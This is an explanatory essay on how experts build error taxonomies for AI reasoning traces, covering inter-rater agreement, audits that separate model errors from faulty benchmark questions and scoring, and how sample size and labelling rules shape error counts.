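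In a separate part of *EngTrace*, three engineers assigned an error category to each of 137 wrong answers. They worked through six questions in a fixed order, from whether the model had invented a value or equation to whether it had made a calculation error, and stopped at the first "yes". The paper describes agreement as high for all four models tested, though it was lowest for gpt-oss-20b, whose errors were spread most widely across the conceptual categories.

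This procedure gives the engineers fewer chances to disagree. An automatic check had already marked every answer wrong, so they rarely had to decide whether there was an error, although they could answer that there was none. They also didn't have to choose a step. If a solution contained a wrong formula and then an arithmetic mistake, they classified it under "formula" because that question came first.

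When experts test for errors in a fixed order, they can agree on the labels even though the counts depend on the order chosen. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had a model look for several kinds of error in 1,546 failed attempts at maths word problems. Half of the failures showed evidence of more than one kind. When each failure could have only one label, the order of the tests largely decided which label it got. The share labelled "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a required part of the problem and later drops or misuses it, ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% depending only on the order. The engineers' order, from the most fundamental error to the least, is sensible, but a different order could have given different counts even if the experts had agreed perfectly.

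Beesetty also had native speakers of eleven languages review 179 of the attempts. They and the model agreed almost perfectly on whether the answer was right (kappa 0.932), but barely more than chance would predict on whether a wrong answer showed compositional collapse (kappa 0.093). Rare labels don't explain the low kappa, since raw agreement was only 50.7% and both PABAK and AC1 were close to zero.

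The category could have been too vague for anyone to apply, so Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language relabel the 142 wrong answers. Kappa was 0.659 on the 121 answers for which both people gave a definite verdict. People could apply the category fairly consistently when they had a short definition, one example and a yes-or-no question. The model had worked from a broader definition with no example, and much of the gap closed when it received the human instructions.

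The human result depends on those conditions too. Both reviewers saw the same example and may have adopted the same narrow reading of the category. The second reviewers marked 21 attempts "unclear", and counting these all as "yes" would lower kappa to 0.467. Even so, the study suggests that a taxonomy needs to come with its definitions and examples, because people may understand a category's name differently.

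Defining error categories doesn't settle every borderline case. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of how models handle text presented as images, two experts and two models used shared guidelines to sort errors into seven categories. The experts' agreed label matched both models' labels for 68.2% of errors. Many disagreements were about whether misapplied knowledge was a conceptual error or a reasoning error, a distinction that many taxonomies draw. The comparison combined the two experts' labels into one set, so it doesn't show how often they disagreed with each other.

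Leaving out hard cases can also raise agreement. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled traces with 17 error codes, and the comparison excluded nine cases with unresolved outcomes. The two agreed on 85.0% of a screened set of 347 yes-or-no decisions. Most codes won't apply to a given trace, so two graders can reach a high percentage mainly by agreeing that codes don't apply. Elsewhere in the study, 88.0% raw agreement between a model and the human annotators came with a kappa of only 0.538.

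### Ratings of reasoning quality

Experts' agreement on overall quality is even less predictable. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked five clinicians to rate models' explanations of their predictions about hospital patients. The clinicians used a five-point scale for accuracy and safety, for reasoning and completeness, and for clarity and usefulness. Across four prediction tasks, kappa ranged from 0.26 to 0.79.

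The highest and lowest agreement came from the same task, predicting deaths in hospital from structured records. The clinicians agreed well on whether the explanations were accurate and safe (kappa 0.79) but poorly on whether the reasoning was logical and complete (0.26). They could check accuracy against the patient's record, while completeness depended on which risk factors each considered essential. The pattern reversed for predictions of readmission from the same kind of records, where kappa was higher for reasoning (0.67) than for accuracy (0.41).

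These differences may be largely noise. Each clinician rated five cases per task, so each task had 25 ratings. Measuring agreement on a case takes at least two ratings, so each kappa is based on at most 12 cases. The clinicians also knew what had happened to the patients, which may have brought their ratings closer together.

Zhu and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two graders but treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as seriously as one between 1 and 5. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for close ratings and would suit a five-point scale better.

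### One expert or several?

In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) prefer a single domain expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", to several. They teach engineers to evaluate AI products, and their advice is for companies that want to find and fix faults. Their longer guide, *AI Evals*, argues that giving one person the final word keeps the standard consistent and avoids disputes that stall the work. If a product seems to need five experts to judge one interaction, they suspect that its scope is too broad.

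There is a good case for using a single reader while the error categories are still taking shape. Someone who has read every trace can notice that two notes describe the same mistake, whereas several readers may use different words for it. One reader also costs less. If the purpose is to decide what to fix next, a few wrong labels will rarely change the decision.

The drawback is that nobody can tell how many labels are misplaced. An expert can grade some traces a second time without seeing the first grades, as the *EngTrace* engineers did with seven solutions each. Their two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.828, so even the same person doesn't always give the same label. But regrading won't reveal a mistake the expert makes both times, perhaps because they misunderstand a rule or hold a minority view of a disputed treatment.

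A second independent expert can expose that kind of error. Comparing the two experts' labels shows which labels would change with a different reader, but not who is right, and two experts with the same training may share a blind spot. Disagreement matters when researchers publish the share of failures in each category or compare models by those shares. If two experts would put a category at 20% and 35% of failures, a difference of five points between models means very little.

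When there are several graders, advocates of both approaches recommend labelling first and discussing disagreements afterwards. Husain and Shankar recommend that graders label independently, measure their agreement, and then discuss which rule caused each dispute. The team should then revise the rule and relabel the affected cases, and a designated expert should decide any disputes that remain. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the continued training of language models, similarly recommends that experts finish the full round of labelling before discussing cases, and that they discuss only selected cases because their time is expensive.

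A study can report its coders' disagreements alongside its final labels. In *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), two people coded documents independently, and the researchers calculated kappa before anyone resolved the differences. Their registered plan required the adjudicator to review disputed items in random order without knowing the running totals. It also required them to publish the results under each coder's labels as well as the final ones. The adjudicator was an author who knew the hypotheses, a weakness the paper acknowledges, but readers can see how far the results depend on that author's rulings.

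The same approach would work for an error taxonomy. One expert could label every trace while a second independently labels a random sample, much as the *CodeTracer* team double-checked 15% of its runs. The sample needs enough flawed traces to measure agreement precisely. Even with 121 pairs of labels, Beesetty's kappa of 0.659 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.514 to 0.785. If one trace in ten has an error, a team would need to read about 1,200 traces to find that many flawed ones.

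## Which apparent errors are faults in the test?

When a model's final answer differs from the reference answer, a reviewer has to determine whether the model, the scoring or the benchmark is at fault before categorizing the case. Otherwise, a reviewer who trusts the reference answer will search a sound trace for a mistake and probably record one.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists decide this for apparent errors on six benchmarks.

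A *model error* is a wrong answer to a sound question that has a correct reference answer. In one question, the task was to add three symmetry factors, numbers that correct for counting equivalent diagrams more than once. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the right factors (48, 16 and 128), but in all four attempts it added their reciprocals, which gives 35/384 instead of 192.

In one *scoring error*, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope around three balls as P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, but the scoring program gave no credit.

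The reference answer to a question about the apparent angles between stars was −√2, which is a *benchmark error*. The question asks for a ratio of two terms of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither term can be negative, so the ratio cannot be either. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct. The benchmark's solution has the correct algebraic expression but an arithmetic error in the last line.

### Re-grading six physics benchmarks

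Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, audited four benchmarks, considering only text questions with a definite final answer. To save the experts' time, they limited the audit to questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The model had up to five attempts at each question in HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam) and PHYBench. It had one attempt at each of 100 random questions from PRISM-Physics and from UGPhysics. It tried 502 questions in total, and its answers to 250 were marked wrong.

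Doctoral students in physics reviewed those 250 questions, choosing questions in areas they knew. They saw the question, the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI system. Two students reviewed each of 196 questions, and one student reviewed each of the other 54. The pairs chose the same label 71% of the time, and a third review settled the remaining 56 cases.

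For the other two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (research-level physics), experts reviewed questions whether or not the model had passed them, and repaired faulty ones where they could. They covered all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark but only 56 of the 70 in CritPt, because the team lacked specialists for the rest. One expert reviewed each question and was asked to outline an approach before reading any reference solution.

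| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Scoring errors | Model errors | GPT-5.6 Sol's score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 rejected, of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.28% → 78.66% |
| PHYBench | 56 rejected, of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.50% → 90.23% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 rejected, of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.00% → 94.59% |
| UGPhysics | 22 rejected, of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.00% → 92.07% |
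| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 61.00% → 87.24% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 32.29% → 87.50% |

The scores are averages over four attempts, except the first CritPt figure, which an outside evaluator obtained from five attempts at all 70 questions. The later scores cover only the questions the experts kept or repaired.

The main fault differed by benchmark. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, fixed scoring rules rejected a correct answer in 88 of the 130 cases reviewed. On HLE-Physics, the scoring was mostly sound, and the main fault was in the questions or reference answers.

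CritPt is harder to interpret because its official reference answers are secret and the reviewers had to derive their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.59% against those derived answers on the 56 questions with their original wording, so faulty wording explains little of the rise. The official reference answers or the official scoring must account for most of it, but no one can tell which without access to them.

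### The effect on a taxonomy

Of the 98 failures on HLE-Physics, 90 (92%) were benchmark or scoring errors and eight were model errors. If a researcher had sorted all 98 into categories as model errors, a category with twelve cases would contain about one actual model error, assuming those eight were spread evenly.

The false categories could look plausible. The question about the stars would go under "arithmetic slip", although the slip was in the reference solution. A PRISM-Physics question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving any distance or timing data. The model replied that the answer could not be determined, which a reviewer might label "fails to commit to an answer". A UGPhysics question asked whether a lightly damped particle can ever return to its equilibrium position sooner than a critically damped one. The model correctly answered yes, but the reference answer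 was no, so a reviewer who trusted the reference might record "misunderstands damping".

Medical benchmarks can have faulty questions too. An audit of MedQA removed 26 of 63 apparent errors. Even when benchmark makers are careful, choosing questions that models persistently fail concentrates the faulty ones, because even a very good model can't reliably match a wrong reference answer. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect with 66 image classifiers on a large set of photographs that people had since relabelled. About 11% of all the original labels were wrong, but the share was 61% among the images that every classifier got wrong. Similarly, the 86 faulty questions found among 98 failures on HLE-Physics show that at least 86 of its 202 text questions (43%) are faulty, but the 88% rate among the failures can't be applied to the whole benchmark.

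Removing the faulty cases leaves very few errors to classify. The four audits of rejected answers found twelve model errors in total, and that count depends on close calls. In another 22 cases, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. Counting all of those as model errors would bring the total to at most 34 out of 250. Most of the failures would still not be the model's, but a taxonomy could have nearly three times as many errors to classify.

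The labelling rule also hides some errors. Each case got one label, and a defect in the question took precedence, so a trace with a real mistake counted as a benchmark error if the question was faulty too. The rule is reasonable for correcting a score, but someone studying reasoning could still read those traces for false steps.

Ansari and colleagues got better evidence about the model's errors by retesting it on the corrected benchmarks. They examined the 45 questions on which it gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts, and described three recurring patterns. The model answered a related question instead of the one asked, as with the symmetry factors. It overlooked cases that the question allowed. It also applied valid results where their conditions did not hold, for example by using a centre-of-mass argument on the landing points of fragments that could land at different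 times.

### The trouble with auditing only failures

If experts review only the answers marked wrong, their corrections can raise a model's score but not lower it. When the reference answer is wrong and the model makes the same mistake, the answer is marked correct and no expert reads it.

On HLE-Physics, the model's score rose from 47.28% on 202 questions to 78.66% on the 116 that remained after the audit. The number of correct answers went from about 96 to about 91, so the score rose almost entirely because the audit removed questions the model was failing. Removing them was right if they were faulty, as the reviewers found. But nobody had audited 104 of the remaining 116 questions, because the scoring had accepted an answer to each. Any faulty ones among them still count in the model's favour.

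In its guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, warns against rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree. In its example, a new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of 220 people. Rechecking the nine disagreements, and correcting the older test where it was wrong, raises the agreement to 219. But a check of all 220 people shows that both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 on whom they agreed. Rechecking only the disagreements can never lower the agreement figure, and even settling them by coin toss would raise it. The FDA advises rechecking at least some of the cases where the tests agree.

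Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after the exclusions cover different questions. But they say the model often solved an excluded question correctly despite the wrong reference answer, so they weren't just discarding questions it couldn't do. This supports the exclusions but provides no evidence about the accepted answers that nobody read.

Their audit of CMT-Benchmark is a better response, because the experts read every question and the score still rose by 26 points. Before the repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol had at least one answer accepted on 36 of the 50 questions. If the experts had reviewed only the other 14, they would have missed at least 16 of the 30 faulty questions. The model may still have deserved credit on some of those 16, since it can correctly answer a question that omits a convention if it happens to choose the intended one.

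Wrong answers probably rarely match wrong reference answers when the answer is a long number or a formula. A match is more likely on multiple-choice questions, or when the model has memorised a published solution that contains the mistake. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a rough guide in *HLE-Verified*, because they checked every question in Humanity's Last Exam regardless of how models had done. They found 668 questions sound, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Models had originally scored between 8% and 20% on the questions whose wording or reference answer they changed.

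If those rates applied to HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed between 7 and 22 faulty questions in addition to the 86 it failed. Excluding these as well would reduce its corrected score from 79% to between 74% and 77%. The models Zhai and colleagues tested were older, and the calculation assumes full marks on the faulty passes, so these numbers only indicate the likely size of the bias. The bias looks modest compared with a rise of 31 points.

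Hu, Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern in *SciCode-Verified* (2026), an audit of all 65 test problems in SciCode, a benchmark that asks for working scientific programs. Of the 262 defects they classified, 192 caused correct work to fail, 8 made a test too lenient and 62 did neither. But tests in other benchmarks can be too lenient. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit that added tests to SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and exposed faulty repairs that the original tests had accepted.

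A two-sided audit would include some, but not necessarily all, of the accepted answers. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a set of 380 multiple-choice questions in bioengineering, experts reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models got right and 20 that all 21 models got right. A random sample of accepted answers would be more useful than these extremes, because it allows an estimate for the whole benchmark. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* gives a statistical method for such a design in medical testing. The sample has to be reasonably large, because even if experts read 30 accepted answers and found nothing wrong, the true share of faulty ones could still be as high as about 10%.

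The reviewers should also see accepted and rejected answers mixed together, with the marks hidden, so that they look equally hard for faults in both. This matters more for a taxonomy than for a score, because a few undetected wrong answers barely change an average but may be the only examples of a mistake that the model shares with the people who wrote the test.

### When an expert and a model disagree

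In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 50 unpublished research calculations contributed by specialists in theoretical physics. They first thought the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had made errors on several problems. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the human solutions. Once the specialists corrected these, all the model's answers to those problems were right. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution to the one problem it failed relies on some play on the terms in the question.

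The people who wrote the problems made the corrections after a disagreement with the model prompted them to look again. The paper doesn't report a similar check of the solutions that matched GPT-6 Astra's answers. Chance matches are very unlikely, because the answers are mostly numbers that nobody could guess. But some of the specialists used AI tools to solve their own problems, so their solutions and the model's could contain the same mistake.

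A problem's author is the best judge of what the question was supposed to mean, but an independent specialist is a better judge of whether the solution is right, since the author has already missed the mistake once. Hu and colleagues had a second expert recheck every correction to SciCode. They judged that only someone who knew the relevant physics or mathematics could recognise 150 of the 192 defects that caused correct work to fail.

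A specialist's judgment can become less independent if a model helps with the review. The students in the Yale audit read an AI-written assessment before choosing a label, and the paper doesn't report how often their labels differed from it. Reviewers of CritPt could use AI tools while deriving the new reference answers, but had to verify the results themselves. If a tool and the tested model made the same mistake, and the reviewer missed it, the model's wrong answer would become the reference answer. Having the specialist solve the problem first would reduce the risk here too.

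Some questions are too ambiguous to have one right answer. One CritPt question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. The reviewer could only resolve this by adding the missing formula to the question. Other disputes are beyond the available experts, so Zhai and colleagues kept an "uncertain" label. They left the status of the reference answer open for roughly two thirds of the physics questions that failed their first check. The Yale students had no such label and had to attribute each error to the model, the scoring or the benchmark, so some of their 86 benchmark errors on HLE-Physics may be cases that another team would have left unresolved. A taxonomy of model errors should exclude those cases either way, but a corrected score that drops them all as faulty is less certain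 than it looks.

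## How are experts' notes grouped and filtered into a taxonomy?

After reviewers set aside the faulty questions, they still have notes worded in different ways. One expert may write "ignored the lab results" and another "missed the raised prothrombin time" about the same mistake. To build a taxonomy, reviewers have to decide which notes describe the same kind of error, write rules that would lead someone else to the same decision, and choose which categories to keep. All of these choices affect the final counts.

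### From free notes to categories

Experts usually start with open coding, describing each error in their own words. If they started with a fixed list, they might force errors into its categories and overlook kinds it lacks. Next, they merge descriptions that mean the same thing, group related ones, and define each group. Finally, they relabel the original traces using these definitions and test the definitions on new traces.

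Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CALM Before the STORM*, followed much of this procedure for optimization modelling, which turns a practical problem, such as shipping cargo at the lowest cost, into equations that a program called a solver can work out. A small open model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote solutions to 50 problems of varied type and difficulty. Four graduate students with backgrounds in operations research and related subjects each read all 50 solutions independently and gave every flaw a short tag and a one-sentence explanation.

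The four then combined their tags into one list and grouped those with similar meanings. For example, "manual-calculation-error", "avoids-solver" and "solves-by-hand" went into a cluster for solving the problem in words too early. They defined each cluster and, over several rounds of discussion, merged or revised any that overlapped. They ended up with seven flaws and placed six of them in two broader groups.

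| Flaw | What the model does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Premature solving in words | Works out the solution by hand instead of writing solver code | Distrust of code |
| Fragmented coding | Writes several small or broken pieces of code instead of one program | Distrust of code |
| Redundant manual checking | Recalculates by hand what the solver has already given | Distrust of code |
| No sanity check | Gets correct output and answers without considering whether it is plausible | Lack of expertise |
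| Flawed reasoning or modelling | Misreads the problem or sets up the wrong equations, and gets a wrong answer | Lack of expertise |
| Implementation error | Sets up the right equations but codes them wrongly, and gets a wrong answer | Lack of expertise |
| Protocol violation | Breaks an instruction, such as how to present the answer | Procedural |

The first three flaws are forms of inefficient work, and a trace can have all of them without containing a false claim. A grader who marked only the first false step would miss them. Including them made sense for Tang and colleagues, who wanted to train a model to work more like an expert.

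The definitions also exclude some real mistakes. In one of the paper's example problems, a company must move 25 tons of cargo. Trucks can carry 10 tons at $100 a ton, planes 20 tons at $120 a ton, and ships 30 tons at $130 a ton, but the company can't use both trucks and ships. The cheapest plan is to send 10 tons by truck and 15 by plane, for $2,800. A model that left out the rule against using both trucks and ships would reach the same plan. The omission wouldn't count as "flawed reasoning or modelling" because that definition requires a wrong answer.

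The paper doesn't report how many different tags the students used, how often they noticed the same flaws, or whether they relabelled the 50 responses with the final definitions. To count flaws in a larger sample, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled thousands of responses, assigning at most two flaws to each. Its labels matched an expert's on 93.3% of 30 randomly chosen responses. Distrust of code was the more common problem on easier benchmarks, while lack of expertise was more common on the hardest.

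Tang and colleagues then used the seven flaws to correct the model's work. Gemini read each trace with the flaw definitions and the reference answer, and replaced the first flawed passage with a short hint in the model's own voice. One hint was that a fractional number of cars isn't practical, so the equations must lack a whole-number constraint. The model continued from the hint, and Gemini could intervene up to five times per problem. These edits changed less than 2.6% of the text.

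The team trained the model on 112 corrected traces that had right answers and no remaining flaws. This raised its average accuracy on five benchmarks only from 57.1% to 58.7%. Reinforcement learning on other problems, with a reward for each right answer, then raised the average to 68.9%. Training the original model on 3,000 published solutions without reasoning had lowered its average to 51.2%.

Most of the gain came from the practice, but the hints may have made the practice more effective. A copy of the model first trained on the uncorrected traces for the same 112 problems learned more slowly and didn't catch up. Some of those traces presumably had wrong answers, so the benefit may have come from correct examples in general. The team also didn't try hints written without the seven categories, so a strong model that knew the right answer might have corrected the traces just as well without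 a taxonomy.

### Writing the rules and deciding when to stop

A category needs a rule for what it excludes as well as what it includes. In the creatinine trace, for example, "arithmetic error" should cover the incorrect subtraction but not the later step that uses its result.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models check their own engineering code, gives a good template. Each entry in its codebook has a name, a description, criteria for applying and excluding the category, and examples. Model graders could also choose "other" and explain what the existing categories had missed. The researchers reviewed those cases alongside the original traces and revised the definitions.

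Revising a definition can make earlier labels wrong. Suppose experts have read 20 traces when they split "missed information" into "misread a value" and "ignored a value". They need to return to those traces, because the old label doesn't show which of the two applies.

Annotators can stop revising a taxonomy when new traces no longer require new categories. For *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), a study of coding models, annotators reviewed four rounds of 12 traces. Each round had six correct and six incorrect solutions, with equal numbers of short, medium and long traces. Three people labeled the first round in their own words, and two of them applied and revised the categories in the other rounds. After the fourth round, they found no repeated pattern that required a new category or a rule change, so they kept the final list at six categories.

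This is a sensible rule, but one round without a new category is weak evidence that the list is complete. A pattern that occurs in one trace in twenty has a 54% chance of being absent from a random 12. The chance falls to about 9% over all 48 traces. But the first two rounds covered writing code and the last two covered fixing bugs, so a pattern that occurs at the same rate in only one of those tasks would have just 24 traces in which to appear and a 29% chance of being missed.

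*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* used agreement between graders, measured by kappa, to decide when to stop refining the taxonomy. High agreement shows that graders can apply the categories consistently. But they could agree perfectly while using a list that lacks a common error, so the two stopping rules work best together.

### The MedQA taxonomy

Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, built a taxonomy from the errors OpenAI's o1 made on MedQA, a benchmark of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model got 63 of 1,273 questions wrong. The researchers looked up each of these questions in the commercial question bank it came from and found that 26 were faulty.

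Fourteen of those questions depended on a missing figure. One referred to a graph of the pressure and volume in a patient's heart, which MedQA doesn't include. Another, about a woman with heartburn, didn't refer to its missing image, a chest scan that showed lung damage and pointed to the right diagnosis.

The other 12 questions were ambiguous, and the question banks had since corrected them. One described a three-month-old girl with a heart murmur who had trouble feeding. The reference answer was a deletion on chromosome 22, but the options also included exposure to alcohol in the womb. The corrected question adds that her muscles go into spasm during a blood pressure reading, a characteristic sign of the deletion.

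Neither o1 nor the smaller o3-mini pointed out a problem with any of the 26 questions. A newer model, GPT-5.2 Pro, pointed out five missing figures and one ambiguity.

Two authors, a physician and a biomedical informatics researcher, coded the remaining 37 errors in batches of five. They read each batch independently, described the errors in their own words, then met to agree on a coding guideline before starting the next. The paper doesn't mention relabelling the earlier batches with the final guideline or report how often the two agreed before their meetings.

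They ended with four categories, divided into nine subcategories:

- *Information synthesis errors* give too much weight to the wrong details. In a case of lung cancer, the trace dwelt on the patient's exposure to asbestos and neglected his weight loss, anaemia and decades of heavy smoking.
- *Therapeutic decision errors* include misapplied guidelines, poor weighing of risks, misunderstood drugs and settling on a plan too early. One trace chose griseofulvin for a fungal skin infection when guidelines recommended itraconazole.
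- *Diagnostic reasoning errors* are failures to connect findings with the mechanism of a disease, or to complete tests before acting. For an infant with signs of head trauma, one trace put involving social services ahead of an urgent brain scan.
- *Foundational principle errors* concern ethics and statistics, such as confusing two kinds of bias in a study.

The researchers then gave the same 37 questions to three other models and classified their wrong answers.

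| Category | o1 | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information synthesis | 11 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Therapeutic decision | 11 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 9 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Foundational principles | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| All errors | 37 | 22 | 19 | 23 |

The researchers chose the 37 questions because o1 had answered them incorrectly, so its score of zero doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four models.

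The choice of questions also leaves out most of the other models' errors. If a model failed 100 of the 1,273 MedQA questions, at most 37 of those failures could appear in the table. A type of mistake that the model often made but o1 never did might be missing from the table, and it might not fit any of the categories, which came from o1's errors.

The counts in the table provide little support for Liu and colleagues' interpretation that the models have distinct error profiles. A chi-square test of whether every model has the same mix of errors gives 3.9 with nine degrees of freedom. If the mix were the same, chance would produce differences at least that large about nine times in ten. This is only a rough check, since some expected counts are small and the models answered the same questions, but the models could easily share one profile.

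Individual traces give better evidence that models fail in different ways. One question required connecting a lack of the antibody IgA with coeliac disease, and coeliac disease with poor absorption of vitamins. The right option described the effects of vitamin E deficiency. o1 identified those effects but didn't connect them with the lack of IgA. GPT-4.5 associated them with inherited disorders and ruled the option out, while o3-mini favoured the only option that mentioned antibodies.

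The traces weren't fully comparable. DeepSeek-R1 returned its raw reasoning, but the researchers had to ask some of the other models for step-by-step working. DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 11,055 characters, while o3-mini's averaged 1,319. A coder who must pick one label has more mistakes to choose from in a long trace that changes direction several times.

Liu and colleagues also note that their taxonomy misses faulty reasoning behind right answers, because they read only traces with wrong ones. They then altered a smaller model's internal activity to try to improve its answers, but that experiment didn't test whether their categories were complete.

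### What 37 errors can show

The 37 errors would give only rough percentages even if they were a random sample of the errors o1 makes on exam questions. Information synthesis accounts for 11 of them, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 46%. Foundational principles account for six, or 16%, with an interval of about 8% to 31%. The intervals overlap so much that information synthesis, the largest category in the sample, might not be more common than foundational principles, the smallest, among all the errors o1 makes on such questions.

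Small samples can also miss a category altogether. If a pattern accounts for 5% of errors, there is a 15% chance (0.95^37) that none of the 37 errors will show it. It would take 59 errors to bring that chance below 5%.

If a team requires a category to appear at least twice in 37 errors, it would often discard or never see a pattern behind 5% of errors. Such a pattern has a 44% chance of appearing once or not at all among 37 errors.

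To estimate a share of 30% to within five percentage points, researchers would need about 320 errors. At the rate in the MedQA study, where 1,273 questions yielded 37 usable errors, they would need about 11,000 questions. They would need even more questions for more accurate models. A taxonomy from a few dozen errors can still be a useful list of things that go wrong, but its percentages are too uncertain to rank the types of error by frequency.

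### Which categories to keep

Requiring a minimum frequency keeps one odd trace from becoming a category, but it can also remove a pattern that turns out to be important. In the MedQA study, only one of o1's 37 errors was settling on an answer too early. Liu and colleagues kept the subcategory anyway, and it then accounted for seven of the other models' 64 errors. Misapplied guidelines were more common in o1, with four errors compared with two from the other models combined. A team could mark rare categories as provisional until it has read more traces. It may also want to keep a category for a rare error that could seriously harm a patient.

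The frequency of an error type should be the number of different questions it appears in, not the number of attempts. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested two modes of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 193 questions from a British exam for physicians, asking each mode every question three times. The faster mode made 30 errors, but on only 12 questions. Three of the errors were "omission bias", the failure to act on a key detail, and all three came from the same question.

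Two categories *overlap* if errors often fit both. In one MedQA trace, o1 chose a blood thinner for a patient after a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, when the next step should have been a scan of the blood vessels. Liu and colleagues classified this as a departure from diagnostic protocol, but it could also count as a misapplied guideline. Coders can merge two such categories or write a rule that decides between them. Merging makes the labels easier to apply but loses detail that might help someone fix the problem.

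Some tags overlap with nearly all the others because they describe the effect of an error. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on a model's answers. The scientists and the system's developer then labeled the comments with 49 different tags, 15 used only by the scientists and 14 only by the developer. In three two-hour meetings, the team reduced the tags to 20 error patterns in seven categories, such as incomplete answers and failures to combine information from several papers.

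The scientists had used "misleading" as a code, but the team dropped it because many kinds of error can mislead a reader. The schema covers answers, not reasoning traces, so it includes wordiness and invented citations but has no category for an error inherited from an earlier step.

Poor agreement among experts is another reason to revise or remove a category. It led Yeadon and colleagues to drop their error-type field after a pilot. Sometimes a clearer definition or an example resolves the disagreement. If experts still can't tell two categories apart, separate percentages for them give a false impression of precision.

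Some errors fit no category, and a study needs to report how many. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chemistry laboratory decisions, using photographs, instrument readings and other evidence. On a set of 100 questions, three leading models gave 266 responses that received less than full marks, and two experts reviewed them all. The experts compared notes and agreed on six error types, but labeled only 159 responses. They could not clearly identify an error in the other 107 (40%).

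The unlabelled group is larger than any of the six categories. Some of those responses may have lacked a detail needed for full marks, while others may share a pattern that the experts didn't recognise. Leaving them unlabelled was better than forcing them into a category. But someone who reads "40% of errors were misread evidence" could easily think the experts had explained every imperfect response.

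A catch-all category lets a team count errors that fit no specific type. *FormalRx* (2026), which classifies errors in translating mathematics into a language that computers can check, has 28 categories. A few of them apply when no specific type fits, and record only where the error occurs, such as in the conclusion of a statement. Every error then gets a category, but a label like "conclusion error" doesn't explain what went wrong. If many errors get such labels, the team should reread them to look for a missing category.

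### One label, several labels or a ranked list

A trace often contains more than one mistake, so the count for each error type depends on how many labels a trace can have. Suppose experts read ten traces with wrong answers. The model misreads the question in four, relies on a false fact in two and makes an arithmetic error in one. In the remaining three, it both misreads the question and relies on a false fact. Misreading is counted seven times if a trace can have several labels, but could be counted as few as four times if each trace gets only one.

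| Counting rule | Misread question | False fact | Arithmetic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label that applies | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| First that applies, starting with misreading | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| First that applies, starting with false facts | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| The main error, chosen by an expert | 4 to 7 | 2 to 5 | 1 |

Nothing about the traces changes from row to row, but either misreading or false facts can come out as the most common error.

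Labeling one main error per trace produces percentages that add up to 100 and are easy to compare, but someone has to decide which error matters most. Diyasena and colleagues asked reviewers to find where the explanation first departed from correct reasoning, then label the main error responsible but not the errors that followed from it. Two reviewers agreed well on the labels (kappa 0.782). However, the researchers acknowledge that many responses contained several biases, and the counts don't show how often secondary problems occurred.

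A *ranked list* determines in advance which type to assign when a response fits several. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) sorts wrong answers into five types, in this order of priority: gaps in subject knowledge, misunderstanding, faulty logic, false statements and wrong format. If a response lacks a key medical term and also draws an invalid conclusion, it counts only as a knowledge gap. Each type therefore includes only the responses that fit none of the types ranked above it, an effect that was large in Beesetty's maths study.

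*FormalRx* ranks specific errors above general ones, so a misused logical connective in a conclusion counts as a connective error, which tells readers more than the error's location would. Always ranking a knowledge gap above bad logic is harder to justify. A team that uses a ranked list could record every applicable label before applying the ranking, so that readers can see what the ranking changed.

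Assigning *several labels per trace* keeps the most information but makes percentages easy to misread. The LabOPBench experts assigned 257 labels to 159 responses. The 103 labels for misread evidence make up 40% of all labels, but they cover 65% of the labelled responses and 39% of all 266 imperfect responses. Li and colleagues report the 40% and explain that it is a share of labels, not of responses. They calculated the shares separately for each of the three models and then averaged them, so that a model with more labels didn't count for more.

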